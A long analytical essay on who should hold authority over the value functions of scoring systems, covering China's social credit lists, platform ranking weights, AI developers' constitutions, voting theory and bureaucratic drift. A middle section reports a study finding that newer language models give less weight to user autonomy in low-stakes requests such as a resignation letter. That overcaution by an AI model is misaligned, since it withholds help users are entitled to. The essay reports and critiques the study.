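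The NDRC and the central bank now issue a national list of the penalties permitted across the system. The explanatory note to the 2025 edition, NDRC's *关于《全国失信惩戒措施基础清单（2025年版）》的说明* (2025), describes 14 types of measure, including restrictions on entering a market, holding certain posts, spending money, leaving the country and enrolling in school. Public bodies may not go beyond the list to reduce anyone's rights or add to their duties, unless the measure appears in a law, a national or local regulation, or a policy document of the Party's Central Committee and the State Council. The list therefore constrains a mayor more than it constrains the leadership, because the leadership can authorise a new penalty in a policy document, while a mayor would need a regulation.

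The list can change quickly. The notice that introduced the 2025 edition, NDRC's *关于印发《全国公共信用信息基础目录（2025年版）》和《全国失信惩戒措施基础清单（2025年版）》的通知* (2025), made it valid for two years, but the authorities replaced it after one. They published a draft for public comment on 13 February 2026, a few weeks before issuing the final version in March. An editorial in the financial newspaper Yicai, *以更有效的激励机制促进诚实守信* (2026), explained that the change was meant to stop localities and departments from expanding the penalties.

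Rewards have had a separate national list since November 2026. *事关守信激励措施 两部门作出部署* (Wei, 2026), a Xinhua report, describes more than 200 measures. Government departments provide some of them, such as faster paperwork and fewer inspections. Airlines, financial firms and internet platforms provide others, including easier boarding and membership benefits, and must publish their own conditions. One of the government rewards is extra points in a public credit evaluation, so a good record can raise the score that brings further rewards, much like the loops among law schools and eBay sellers.

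### One agency changes one number

The value function includes how long a penalty lasts as well as its size. The NDRC set general limits on duration in rules that took effect on 1 April 2026 and cover "credit repair", the procedure for removing a bad record. According to CMS's *Corporate Reputation in China*, minor records may stay public for up to three months, general ones for three months to a year, and serious ones for one to three years. A company can apply for removal once the minimum period has passed and it has put the problem right. It should get an answer within ten working days, or twenty in a complex case. If it lies in the application, the lie stays on its record for three years.

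These limits can apply differently across industries because an industry's own regulator may define which offences belong to which level, and its definition takes precedence over the general one. Although the NDRC has formal authority over the framework, regulators control much of how it affects a particular firm.

The National Bureau of Statistics made such a change in October 2026. It keeps a list of companies that have seriously broken the rules on official statistics, for instance by reporting false figures. Under the old rules, a company stayed on the public list for one year and could apply for removal after six months. According to another Xinhua report, *我国进一步完善统计严重失信企业信息公示制度* (Wang, 2026), a listing now lasts between one and three years, and companies must wait a year before applying for removal. The listing also stays public while the company challenges it in an administrative review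 or in court.

The bureau announced the revision on 16 October, and it took effect on 1 December, giving companies about six weeks' notice. Officials said it maintained the deterrent against falsified statistics while giving companies a clearer way to restore their standing, including a new option to apply online. The new range of one to three years matches the NDRC's range for serious records. The bureau may therefore have been aligning its rules with the national framework rather than deciding independently that false statistics had become a worse offence, though the effect on a listed company is the same either way.

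The market regulator also issued revised blacklist rules of its own in June 2026, and they took effect on 15 July, according to LexisNexis' *SAMR Issues Administrative Measures for the List of Entities* (2026). Each revision of this kind has little effect alone, but every regulator can make them, and together they determine how severe the whole system is.

### A grade for every company

In March 2026, the General Office of the State Council issued a plan, approved by the State Council, to link company ratings more closely. Backer (2026) gives the full text and an English translation in *Implementation Plan for Establishing a Comprehensive Evaluation System for Enterprise Credit Status*. Under the plan, the NDRC will rate each company's general compliance with the law, normally on a scale from A to D. Ministries will produce ratings for their own industries and must take the general rating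 into account. Private credit agencies, supervised by the central bank, will continue to judge whether companies are likely to pay their debts.

The plan leaves the ministries a good deal of control. Each decides how much weight the general rating carries in its own rating. The only fixed limit is that a company with a D in the general rating can't receive an A from its industry's regulator. Within that limit, a ministry could give the general rating a weight of 5% or 50%, so the same company might do well in one industry's system and badly in another's.

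Local governments lose some of their freedom to rate companies. They must follow a ministry's national rules for an industry if those exist. If there are none, local governments should in principle not rate companies in that industry, and if they insist, the ministry must approve their rules. The ministries have until the end of 2026 to find and clear up ratings that local governments run without permission.

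The rules must be public, and companies can look up their own results. A company that disagrees with its rating can appeal to the department that issued it. An appeal may be enough to correct a wrong figure, but it is a weak way to challenge the formula, because the department would be judging its own choice of weights.

None of this is based on a national social credit law. The government published a draft in November 2022, but NPC Observer's *Social Credit System Development Law* still listed it as not enacted in January 2026. The legislature's programme for the year, NPCSC's *全国人大常委会2026年度立法工作计划* (2026), lists 15 bills for further debate, 19 for a first reading and a larger group in reserve. The social credit law is in none of these groups, even after a revision in April. The programme allows additions, so a vote is still possible, but none was planned.

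Some Chinese cities have passed their own social credit regulations. The standing committee of the people's congress in Chaoyang, in the north-east, passed one on 25 June 2026, and the provincial legislature approved it on 29 July (Chaoyang Municipal People's Congress, *朝阳市社会信用条例*, 2026). Much of China's national system rests on notices and measures that the agencies themselves can replace. The European Union, by contrast, has banned certain kinds of social scoring by statute, and lifting the ban would take another statute.

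### Platforms

Companies that rank posts or workers can usually change their rules faster than any government can, and with fewer people's consent. In January 2018 Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Facebook, announced that its news feed would favour "meaningful social interactions" between people over passive viewing. He said this would be better for users, even if they spent less time on the site.

Users learned about the aim but not the weights, which became public in 2021 when the *Wall Street Journal* reported on internal documents. A like was worth one point, an emoji reaction or a simple reshare five, and a substantial comment 30, with adjustments for how close the people were to each other. Before those adjustments, a post that drew long, angry comments from ten people would score 300, more than a post with only 200 likes.

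Facebook's researchers found that the change had rewarded outrage and that misinformation and violent content were especially common among reshared posts. Political parties in Europe told the company that they had become more negative because negative posts now reached more people. Staff proposed changes, and Facebook adopted some for political and health content. According to an internal memo from 2020, Zuckerberg was unwilling to extend one of them if it significantly reduced the interactions the company was counting. His unwillingness is evidence of what the company valued, as it would be for any operator that knows about a side effect and could remove it.

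A company can easily change such a number, as Facebook did with the angry emoji. The *Washington Post* reported in 2021 that Facebook at first counted the emoji, like other reactions, as worth five likes, then cut it to four in 2018, to one and a half in early 2020 and to zero that September. After the last cut, users saw less misinformation and less disturbing content, and they were as active as before. Few users can have known about any of these changes. Facebook's parent company, Meta, also reduced political content from 2021 and announced in January 2025 that it would bring it back.

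At X, formerly Twitter, the owner can intervene more directly. In February 2023 the newsletter *Platformer* reported that engineers had multiplied the reach of Elon Musk's posts by up to 1,000 after one of his posts drew fewer views than one by President Biden. The following month the company published part of its ranking code, and soon afterwards the weights. A like counted for 0.5, a reply for 13.5, a reply that the original author engaged with for 75, and a report of abuse for minus 369. Outsiders could read the formula but could not check whether the company was using it.

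In January 2026, X published the code for a replacement, in which a model based on Musk's Grok predicts how each user will react to a post. The system still multiplies each predicted reaction by a weight and adds up the results, but the company left the weights out of that release, so people reading the code can see that replies matter but not how much.

TikTok is unusual because a government forced a change in who controls the formula. A 2024 US law required its Chinese owner, ByteDance, to give up control of the American service or face a ban. A new joint venture took over in January 2026. The software company Oracle and the investment firms Silver Lake and MGX each hold 15%, and ByteDance keeps just under 20%. The venture is responsible for retraining the recommendation algorithm on American users' data, and Oracle hosts it and oversees its security. The law restricted who could control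 the algorithm but left the new owners to decide what it should favour, and users have no more say in that than they had under ByteDance.

Uber's rating system divides authority differently. Passengers rate drivers, and Uber averages each driver's most recent 500 ratings, but the company decides how low the average may fall in each city before a driver risks losing access to the app. If the limit is 4.6 and passengers give only fives and ones, a driver can receive up to 50 one-star ratings out of 500 without falling below it. If Uber raises the limit to 4.7, that number drops to 37, so drivers with 38 to 50 one-star ratings are now at risk even though passengers rate them no differently. A European Union directive on platform work requires companies to tell workers about automated systems that affect them in this way, and member states had until 2 December 2026 to put it into national law.

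### AI developers

The makers of large language models also write down what their systems should value. In January 2026 Anthropic published a new constitution for its Claude models, a long document it uses in training. Its main author is Amanda Askell, a philosopher at the company. Joe Carlsmith wrote substantial parts, and Chris Olah, Jared Kaplan and Holden Karnofsky contributed. Anthropic also asked Claude models for comments. The company expects to revise the text and can do so without outside approval. If the people Claude answers to disagree about safety, the constitution leaves the final decision to Anthropic's official decision-making processes.

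OpenAI's equivalent is the Model Spec, which its staff first published in May 2024 and have amended repeatedly since. The company keeps dated versions and a public log of changes, so outsiders can compare versions. Businesses and users can adjust many of a model's defaults, but only OpenAI can change the top-level rules. It has asked members of the public for their views and adopted some, but it chose which ones.

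Publishing a model's constitution tells people more than Facebook's users knew in 2018. But a constitution is closer to a council's resolution than to a scoring formula, because the model's actual priorities also depend on the training data, how the company grades the model's answers during training, and many small decisions by engineers. A company could leave its constitution unchanged for a year and still release a model with different priorities, perhaps unintentionally.

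### Priorities that change between versions

Mitic, Sedahmed and colleagues (2026), in *The Constitutional Coverage Trilemma in AI Governance*, tried to measure such changes with ten short scenarios. Each scenario sets two of five values (safety, helpfulness, honesty, autonomy and equity) against each other. In one, a user with few savings has had a bad day at work and wants help with a resignation letter. The model can first go over the risks with the user, which counts as helpfulness, or simply write the letter, which counts as autonomy.

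The researchers gave each model ten scenarios in 21 wordings each, and ran each wording twice, reversing the order of the options the second time, for a total of 420 trials per model. They counted an answer only if the model chose the same value both times. A value's weight is its share of the counted answers. Since each value appears in four of the ten scenarios, an even share is 0.2 and the maximum is roughly 0.4.

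They then compared older and newer versions within six families of models. The last column shows how closely the weight of autonomy followed the order of release, from −1 (it fell with every new version) to 1 (it rose with every new version).

| Family | Versions | Change in autonomy's weight, oldest to newest | Trend |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude | 4 | −0.008 | −0.60 |
| GPT | 6 | −0.076 | −0.94 |
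| Gemini | 4 | −0.130 | −0.80 |
| Llama | 4 | −0.036 | −0.80 |
| DeepSeek | 2 | −0.092 | −1 |
| Grok | 2 | +0.089 | +1 |

In five of the six families, autonomy lost weight and equity gained it. The fall in autonomy was concentrated in the two low-stakes scenarios, the resignation letter and a satirical sketch, where the share of answers favouring autonomy fell by 22 percentage points on average. The average hardly changed in the two more dangerous scenarios, about a powerful drone and a patient who wants to stop chemotherapy. Mitic and colleagues conclude that the models had not simply become more careful about danger.

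They also gave the scenarios to 1,649 people in the United States. On the satirical sketch, 74% of those who answered consistently favoured autonomy, compared with 30% of the models' answers. On the resignation letter, most people agreed with the models that the user should hear about the risks first, so the newer models were not moving away from public opinion in every case.

The statistical evidence for a common trend is weak. If each family were equally likely to go up or down, at least five of the six would move in the same direction about 22% of the time. Mitic and colleagues' own test of the oldest and newest versions gives a *p*-value of 0.375, so chance alone would often produce a pattern as strong. They rely instead on a test that also uses every version in between. In that test, shuffling the order of release within each family produces trends as strong as those observed 1.3% of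 the time.

That test gives more weight to families with more versions, so GPT gets almost a third of the total. When all six families count equally, the figure rises from 1.3% to 18%. Mitic and colleagues reply that two versions can't show a trend and shouldn't count as much as six. That is reasonable, but it makes the result depend heavily on a few companies. The test also assumes that, without a trend, any order of versions would be equally likely. If each new model keeps most of its predecessor's behavior and changes a little at random, the family's scores will tend to look like a trend anyway.

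The individual figures also need care. Claude's change of −0.008 is practically zero, and its weight for autonomy went up and down between versions instead of falling steadily. The study measured autonomy by the answers to four stories that the researchers wrote themselves. The larger falls are harder to dismiss. In the low-stakes scenarios, the older DeepSeek model chose autonomy in 18 of 27 counted answers and the newer one in 1 of 35. The study gives good evidence that a new version can have markedly different priorities from the old one, but much weaker evidence that the whole industry is moving in one direction.

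It can't show why the priorities changed. The developer, which is entitled to revise them, may have wanted its model to defer less to users, or the change may have been drift, a by-product of training for something else.

The developer's intentions make little difference to an agency that uses the model. Suppose a city tests a language model and then uses it to decide whether residents have a good excuse for missing a travel target. Later, the supplier replaces it with a newer version that gives less weight to people's own judgement about their lives. The new version would reject excuses that the old one accepted, even though the council had not voted for a change and the city's instructions to the model were the same. This is an inference from the study, which did not examine any public agency, but the same logic applies to the simulated tax planner whose aims came from whichever language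 model was playing the part.

The city would have formal authority over its rule on excuses, but the supplier would have much of the real authority, possibly without knowing that the rule existed. The city might not hear about a change, but it could check for one by testing both versions on a fixed set of cases before switching. At the prices Mitic and colleagues paid, 420 such questions would cost about two dollars at most.

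## Who should have the authority to change it?

Trusting a well-meaning operator to change the value function is dangerous, even if it knows the system best. Some people would let it decide what counts as a good excuse for missing a travel target, though nobody would deliberately leave that decision to a software supplier. In *Aligned with Whom?*, Korinek and Balwit (2022) explain that an operator that cared about everyone equally and knew what they wanted would pursue society's goals as its own. But if it misread those goals, or if people later changed their minds, the supposed altruist "would become a dictator", and nobody could correct it without a democratic process.

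The main alternatives are to give authority to elected politicians or to the people affected. Two other views are that the officials who apply the rules are the greater danger, and that no single function should govern a society, whoever controls it.

### Politicians set the goal, an agency chooses the means

The usual model is the central bank. *How Independent Should a Central Bank Be?* (Debelle and Fischer, 1994) separates two kinds of independence. A bank has *goal independence* if it can set the final aims of monetary policy, for instance by deciding that steady employment matters more than steady prices. It has *instrument independence* if it can choose how to pursue its aims. New Zealand's central bank had only instrument independence, because its governor's contract with the government specified the inflation goal. The US Federal Reserve also had considerable goal independence, because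 its mandate was so vague. A bank ordered to make the money supply grow at a fixed rate would have neither.

The argument for instrument independence starts with a government's temptation to create a short boom before an election, even if inflation follows. Workers and firms learn to expect this and raise wages and prices in advance, so the country gets the inflation without the boom. A central bank outside the electoral cycle has less reason to start a boom. Like the government, a mayor might be tempted to hand out generous travel credits just before a vote.

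Choosing a central bank's goals is a political matter, because bringing inflation down faster usually causes a deeper recession, and someone has to decide how much unemployment people should bear for stable prices. Debelle and Fischer feared that an isolated bank would care too much about inflation. Germany's central bank was among the most independent, yet in the early 1980s Germany lost almost twice as much output as the United States for each point by which inflation fell (3.56 against 1.83), though the difference had been small in the 1970s.

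Debelle and Fischer also compared 17 industrialised countries and concluded that inflation was lower where the law gave the central bank a goal of stable prices and where the bank controlled its own instruments. The rules for appointing its leaders made no clear difference. When the calculation included both features, a legal goal was associated with inflation 2.28 percentage points lower, but the standard error was 1.61, so chance could explain the difference. The cause is also uncertain, because countries that dislike inflation may be the ones that create independent banks. In *Central Bank Independence in Retrospect*, a speech marking 20 years of independence at the Bank of England, Debelle cited later research that added two decades of data and still found a link between instrument independence and low inflation.

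Under this model, a scoring system's council would choose the goal and its operator would choose the formula. But a central bank has few targets, and they are easy to measure. In most countries a separate statistics office publishes the inflation rate, so the bank doesn't measure its own performance. A scoring system may have many goals, and its operator often collects the data on all of them. Debelle and Fischer acknowledge that the theories behind their advice can't deal with a "fuzzy mandate".

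The means are also more political, because a scoring formula has many weights that determine whose conduct counts for more, while an interest rate is a single number. If a council asks only for "lower emissions" and leaves the weights to the operator, the operator has a good deal of goal independence, regardless of the contract's terms.

Central banks faced a milder version of this problem when their work expanded. Debelle still defends the division between goals and instruments, but notes that governments have generally left the newer goal of financial stability vague, and he asks who should define it. He also warns that unconventional policies that work by raising the prices of houses and other assets may have larger effects on who gains and who loses, which can weaken the case for letting the bank choose its instruments.

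Defenders of the model can reply that the council should vote on the important weights as well as the goal. It could decide how much a bus ride counts relative to a walk and leave the emission factor of a diesel engine to engineers. This would answer much of the objection, provided the council can tell which numbers matter. The council could also keep the power to overrule the operator. Debelle and Fischer describe a model by the economist Susanne Lohmann in which a government can overrule its central bank, but doing so also hurts the government. The government never has to overrule the bank, because the threat is enough to make the bank respond more strongly to large shocks.

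### The people affected decide together

A pilot who supervises an autopilot can easily act for everyone on board, because they all want to land safely. Engineers call this arrangement "human in the loop". *Society-in-the-Loop* (Rahwan, 2017) argues that it isn't enough for a system that affects millions of people with conflicting interests, because no single supervisor can speak for them all. Rahwan proposes adding a social contract, in which society agrees on how to trade one value against another, such as security against privacy, and on who benefits and who is left worse off. A speed limit of zero would end road deaths, for example, but nobody wants that, so regulators keep looking for a balance that people accept. Rahwan expects such agreements to change slowly, more like legislation than like a pilot's corrections.

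The best argument for this approach is that experts can predict what a rule will do but can't tell people what to value. The main objection, which the journalist Walter Lippmann raised in the 1920s, is that nobody can be well informed about every policy question, so public opinion is a poor guide to technical ones. Rahwan accepts much of this but replies that the public still shapes moral norms, which must influence the standards by which we judge experts and algorithms.

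He and his colleagues have tried asking the public directly, through an online survey about how driverless cars should behave in ethical dilemmas. It had collected more than 30 million decisions by 2017, which shows that many people will answer moral questions about machines. But the respondents chose to take part, so they may not represent the public, and no carmaker has to follow their answers.

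*AI of the People, by the People, for the People* (Bachmann, Boehmer and colleagues, 2026) identifies points throughout the development of an AI system where a public vote could make a difference. People could decide whether to use AI for a purpose, what data to collect, how to label it and which kind of model to build. They could also decide what to reward in training, which values to instil, whether the system is good enough to release and how to adjust its behaviour in use. A council that controlled only the written objective would have no say in most of these decisions.

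For many of these decisions, Bachmann and colleagues suggest a voting method. To choose a few measures of success from a long list, they would use rules designed for electing committees, which can give minorities a fair share of the places. To set a numerical limit, they suggest methods based on the median. Suppose seven groups say what percentage of honest travellers a fraud filter may wrongly reject, and their answers are 1, 2, 2, 3, 4, 5 and 20. The median is 3 and the average is 5.3. If the last group answers 90 to pull the result its way, the average rises to 15.3 but the median stays at 3.

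They would also require separate authorisation for each new use of a system. Under that rule, Xiamen's operator could not use an earlier approval for travel to justify adding waste sorting to its app.

Bachmann and colleagues also treat the finished system as if it were itself a voting rule:

*f*(*X*, *P*₁, …, *P*ₙ) = *Y*.

*X* is the case the system has to decide, each *P* is what one group says it wants, and *Y* is the outcome. Testers can check the system against standards from social choice theory, the study of how to combine people's preferences. One standard, called participation, is that no group should do worse by stating its preferences than by staying silent. A tester would run many cases with and without each group's input and count how often including it left that group worse off. Equal treatment alone is a weaker standard, because a system could meet it by ignoring every group.

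The framework doesn't specify who counts as affected or how much weight each group should get. It excludes the monitoring of systems already in use, although much drift occurs at that stage. It also leaves the developer off the list of groups because the developer ultimately decides what *f* looks like. A company could therefore hold a vote at every decision point and still keep final authority over *f*.

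### What Arrow's theorem rules out

Mathematics also limits how well any method can combine people's preferences. In 1785 the Marquis de Condorcet observed that majority votes can form a cycle, in which A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A. Suppose three districts of equal size rank three priorities for a travel scheme.

| District | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| North | Clean air | Low fares | Short journeys |
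| Centre | Low fares | Short journeys | Clean air |
| South | Short journeys | Clean air | Low fares |

Clean air beats low fares by two districts to one, low fares beat short journeys, and short journeys beat clean air. If the council votes on two priorities and then votes between the winner and the third, the third always wins, so whoever sets the order of the votes decides the result.

The economist Kenneth Arrow proved in 1950 that this isn't just a quirk of majority voting. His theorem is about rules that turn the rankings of two or more people (but a finite number) into one ranking for society. Each person's ranking covers all the options and is consistent. If there are at least three options, no rule can meet all of these conditions:

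- The rule works for every possible combination of individual rankings.
- Society's ranking always compares every pair of options, and it is consistent: if A is at least as good as B, and B is at least as good as C, then A is at least as good as C.
- If everyone strictly prefers A to B, so does society.
- Society's ranking of A and B depends only on how each person ranks those two.
- There is no dictator, meaning a person whose strict preferences society always adopts, whatever everyone else wants.

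The theorem applies here because a value function that gives every outcome a number also ranks the outcomes. No one can therefore derive such a function from people's rankings alone while meeting every condition. A society can still choose one without a dictator by giving up one of the other conditions, and giving up some of them does little harm.

If the choice is a single number, such as a weekly travel quota, each person usually has a favourite and likes other quotas less the further they are from it. The median favourite then can't lose a majority vote to any other quota. This would have worked for Lahti's basic quota, but it generally fails when people vote on many weights at once.

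A society could also give each option points according to its place in each person's ranking and add up the points. This always produces a complete ranking, but adding or withdrawing a third option can reverse the order of the other two, so whoever draws up the list of options gains power. Alternatively, the society could ask how strongly people feel and add up the gains and losses. Arrow's theorem doesn't cover this method, because the method uses more than rankings, but someone must decide how one person's cleaner air compares with another's higher fare.

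Korinek and Balwit prefer to give up completeness. An AI system would have to follow society's preferences only where members generally agree, for instance that saving lives is good. If "generally" means unanimously, all of Arrow's other conditions hold, but the ranking leaves most real disputes open. Korinek and Balwit suggest near-universal agreement as a looser standard. This could bring back circular rankings, but the risk is small. Each voter must reject at least one step in a circle, so if every step needs 90% support, a circle needs at least ten options. Where there is no agreement, society must either let operators choose for themselves or settle the dispute through its political institutions.

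A related theorem from the 1970s, by Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite, applies to systems like those of Bachmann and colleagues, which choose one outcome instead of ranking them all. If people can have any ranking and at least three outcomes can win, a person can sometimes gain by misreporting what she wants under any rule that involves no chance and has no dictator. A public vote on a value function will therefore always leave some room for tactical voting.

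### Automation as a check on officials

Some philosophers worry less about who writes the rules than about the officials who apply them. *Artificial intelligence, rationalization, and the limits of control in the public sector* (Mökander and Schroeder, 2024) summarises Sparks and Jayaram's argument in *Rule by Automation* (2022). Officials who deal with the public have always had some discretion, even under rules that treat everyone alike, so someone who needs a permit depends partly on the official's will. Software that applies the rule identically to everyone removes this dependence. Sparks and Jayaram conclude that we should support such software for the same reasons we support the rule of law.

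The argument is strongest where officials have a lot of discretion. For instance, a fixed rule in code would stop Ningbo's environmental department from deciding for itself which violations belong on its blacklist.

Mökander and Schroeder agree that automation reduces arbitrariness, but they point out that uneven enforcement has also softened the effect of harsh laws. People might find that they didn't like their government's laws and policies if every one were enforced perfectly. When ticket inspectors keep excusing the same mistake, their leniency also gives managers a reason to review the rule, which managers wouldn't get from a machine that never excuses anyone.

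The argument also does not settle who should control the value function. Automation removes the clerk's discretion but not that of the person who can edit the code. The rule of law restrains both, since it normally requires laws to be public and known in advance. An operator that could rewrite its formula overnight would fail this standard even if the formula treated everyone the same. The case for automation therefore depends on separate limits on who can change the formula.

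### One function for a whole society

Mökander and Schroeder argue against letting an optimiser run even one part of government, using a thought experiment about tax. They imagine a country where almost everyone wants less economic inequality, which they admit is unlikely, and the government uses an AI system to find the taxes that would achieve it. Policymakers first define the goal in terms of income and wealth inequality, with a constraint that stops the system from making everyone equally poor. They then choose what the system may change, such as tax rates, exemptions and credits, and what data it may use, including individual incomes and people's attitudes. The system tries different taxes on different groups, observes how they react and keeps adjusting. The AI Economist did something similar in simulation, but this system would change real people's taxes automatically.

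Mökander and Schroeder object to the system for three reasons, even assuming it works exactly as intended. It would pursue equality at the expense of other values, such as freedom. It would override people's sense of what they owe one another, because it would treat taxpayers as means to an end. And it would undermine people's idea of themselves as self-determining, because it would learn how they behave and use this to shape what they want. Science is supposed to supply only the means to people's ends, but a system that changes people's preferences also changes those ends. Audits and transparency wouldn't solve these problems, because they would arise even in a system that worked as intended.

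The objection about obligation is the weakest, partly because of evidence that Mökander and Schroeder themselves cite. Research comparing Sweden and the United States suggests that people are more willing to obey laws where rules are clear and consistently applied. Swedes can look up what others pay in tax, and most can file a return with one click. Americans dislike taxes partly because they suspect others benefit more from the many exemptions. A well-run automatic system might therefore strengthen people's sense of shared obligation. The objection about self-determination is much harder to answer, because a system that experiments on people to change their behaviour has many opportunities to make them easier to satisfy.

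The government could try to answer the objection about competing values by adding freedom to the goal function, but someone would have to decide how much equality a unit of freedom is worth. In *Democracy in the Era of Artificial Intelligence*, Pournaras, Majumdar and colleagues (2026) point out that there is no established science for choosing which goal function to optimise. They call a one-dimensional goal a gross oversimplification for a society.

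Governments already make these trade-offs. The Dutch parties never published a welfare function, yet their tax plans implied a weight for every income group. Refusing to write the weights down makes them harder to see but doesn't get rid of them. This is the usual reply to people who object to weights as such, and it's a good one, but it doesn't justify putting all the weights in one place. When separate institutions pursue different aims, a person treated badly by one may do better with another, and no single edit can change everyone's life at once.

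Cristianini and Scantamburlo begin with the historian Yuval Harari's argument that twentieth-century democracies were more efficient because they distributed information and power among many people. AI can now process huge amounts of information centrally, so that advantage may disappear. If it does, people who want several limited systems instead of one will have to argue that the protection against error and abuse is worth any loss of efficiency.

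Mökander and Schroeder also concede that an optimiser needs an explicit goal, so politicians can't leave words such as "fairness" undefined. Voters who couldn't follow the algorithm could still argue about whether it should aim for equal incomes or equal opportunities. How much this helps depends on how far the written goal determines what the system does. In the *LLM Economist* simulation, the welfare formula was public, but its result depended on how a language model simulated taxpayers' feelings.

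### Why delegation leads to drift

Whoever has the authority will have to delegate much of the work, since neither a parliament nor a citizens' assembly can update hundreds of numbers every week. Cofone and Strandburg (2026), in *Algorithmic Opacity as a Principal-Agent Problem*, describe those who build and run such systems, in government and often in business, as imperfect agents of the public. Their interests differ from the public's, and secrecy can help them pursue those interests unnoticed. An operator that says it keeps its formula secret to stop cheating may have a good reason, or it may be hiding a bad formula. Cofone and Strandburg therefore don't think operators should decide for themselves what to disclose.

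But openness would not be enough to prevent drift. In the late 1980s, Mathew McCubbins, Roger Noll and Barry Weingast showed how *bureaucratic drift* can happen, where an agency moves away from what legislators agreed even while those legislators are watching.

Suppose a two-chamber parliament wants an agency to discourage driving by deducting points for car trips. One chamber wants to deduct 40 points per trip and the other 55. They pass a law on the understanding that the deduction will be 45, but they let the agency adjust it as conditions change. Each chamber prefers a deduction closer to its own ideal, and both must agree to change the law.

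The agency wants to deduct 60 points. If it did, both chambers would prefer 55, so they would pass a new law to reduce the deduction. But if it deducts 55, the second chamber has what it wants and will block any reduction, and the first chamber can't act alone. The agency can therefore add 10 points to the agreed deduction without being overruled. For the same reason, an agency that wanted 30 could deduct 40.

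The agency's room to drift is the gap between what the two chambers want, here 15 points. If both had wanted 45, the agency could not have moved at all. Passing a law also takes effort, which gives the agency more room. If neither chamber would bother to pass a law for an improvement of less than 3 points, the agency could go almost to 58. Adding a third body with a veto can widen that room but not narrow it, so a rule meant to protect the function from amendment can also make it harder to correct the operator.

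Murray Horn and Kenneth Shepsle pointed out in 1989 that the obvious remedy, giving politicians more control over the agency, creates a different risk, now called *coalitional drift*. The politicians who made the deal will eventually leave, and their successors may use the same controls to undo it.

In the example, suppose the chambers set up a committee that can cut the agency's budget if the deduction strays from 45. This works as long as the committee's members want 45. After an election, a new majority on the committee prefers 52 and threatens budget cuts to get it. The law hasn't changed, and the chambers won't reverse the move because 52 lies between their ideals of 40 and 55. This counts as drift because the committee used the budget to get 52 and the chambers never voted for it.

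Protecting against one kind of drift therefore tends to increase the other. An agency that politicians can't control can follow its own preferences, while one they control closely will follow whoever is in office. A council should keep strong controls only if it fears a captured operator more than its own successors.

None of the alternatives avoids this. A citizens' assembly may be split just as the chambers are, and its members will change. Full automation removes the clerks, but the engineers who maintain the code can do what the agency does in the example. Dividing society among several smaller systems limits how much damage each can do, but gives the same politicians more operators to watch.

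### Three levels of rules

Much of the disagreement is easier to settle if we separate three kinds of decision. Elinor Ostrom, a political scientist who studied how communities share fisheries, forests and water, distinguished between operational, collective-choice and constitutional rules. *Designing Institutions for Autonomous AI* (Törnberg, 2026) uses her distinction to separate everyday activity from decisions about who has authority. We can apply the distinction to a city travel scheme as follows.

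| Level | What the rules settle | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Operational | What people do from day to day | The operator records trips and awards points under the current formula |
| Collective-choice | Who can change the operational rules, and how | The council votes on the main weights after consulting residents |
| Constitutional | Who can change the collective-choice rules | A national law determines whether the council keeps that power |

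The rival proposals are partly compatible because they address different decisions. Automation addresses how the operator should apply the formula. An elected council and the residents affected can share the power to amend the formula, with the council voting and residents proposing or objecting. A society can address the worry about a single function at the constitutional level, by limiting how much of life any one system may score.

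Elected politicians have a better claim to the final vote on the main weights than participants in a consultation do, because voters can remove politicians and election rules already settle who may take part. That claim is weaker when the people most affected can't vote in the city, such as commuters from neighbouring towns.

The separation fails if one body controls more than one level. In Suining, the county's Party committee issued the scoring rules and county officials ran the scheme. At a private platform, the owner can usually run the system, change its formula and decide how future changes will be made. Anyone who wants to challenge the formula then has to appeal to the people who wrote it. Törnberg, writing about institutions for AI agents, argues that people should keep authority over the purposes such systems serve, but that this authority must be accountable to those affected.

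### Who authorises the first body?

Even a careful division of powers depends on initial decisions made outside its own procedures. If a new assembly is to decide how the value function can be amended, someone must first decide who sits in it, who elects them and how large a majority they need. The assembly can't make these decisions itself, because it doesn't exist until they are made.

Bachmann and colleagues want people to decide democratically how much weight each group's preferences should get, for instance through a deliberative council advised by experts. But choosing the council already gives some people more weight than others. A vote could settle who chooses it, but someone would first have to decide who can vote.

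Real constitutions have the same gap. Amending the Articles of Confederation, the first constitution of the United States, required the agreement of every state's legislature. The drafters of the 1787 Constitution declared that once special conventions in nine of the thirteen states ratified it, it would take effect among the ratifying states. The old rules gave them no power to do this. The new constitution gained its authority because people went on to accept it and govern themselves by it.

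Most scoring systems can avoid the worst of the problem by relying on an authority that already exists. A city council had voters, a boundary and a procedure before the travel scheme began. The council's own authority rests on a constitution that nobody could authorise in advance either, but at least the scheme's operator didn't design it. Finding an existing authority is much harder for a global platform, because no legislature represents all its users. If the company picks an assembly of users, it has decided who gets a say before the assembly meets.

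The other option is to let a provisional body start work and ask people later whether they accept it, as the Americans in effect did. This is riskier for a scoring system than for an ordinary constitution, because living under the scores may have shaped people's approval. A later vote is better evidence of consent if the provisional body's powers were narrow and it could not score people on how they voted, campaigned or criticised it.

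## Which rules and design choices would limit drift?

Even a body with a good claim to authority can lose control of the system it authorised in three ways, and most safeguards deal with only one or two. *Conduct drift* occurs when the rule stays the same but people find easier ways to score well under it, or circumstances change. *Value drift* occurs when the system alters the values by which people judge it. *Rule drift* occurs when an operator, a supplier or a new committee majority changes the rule without the authorised body's agreement.

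### Making the rule harder to change

The usual protection against rule drift is entrenchment, which makes a rule harder to change than ordinary rules. But a voting threshold high enough to stop bad amendments also stops good ones. Suppose nine councillors vote independently on changes to a travel scheme's formula. Each has an 80% chance of supporting a needed correction and a 40% chance of supporting a harmful change.

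| Votes required | Needed correction passes | Harmful change passes |
|---|---|---|
| 5 of 9 | 98% | 27% |
| 6 of 9 | 91% | 10% |
| 7 of 9 | 74% | 3% |
| 8 of 9 | 44% | 0.4% |

Requiring six votes instead of five is worthwhile because it stops most of the harmful changes and blocks few corrections. Requiring eight instead of seven blocks 30 more corrections in every hundred and stops only two more harmful changes. These probabilities are invented, and real councillors often vote by party. When they do, a supermajority rule mostly lets the opposition veto good and bad changes.

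Entrenchment can also make conduct drift worse. If commuters have learned to fake bicycle trips and the council can't get the sixth vote it needs to change the formula, the commuters keep collecting payments for those trips.

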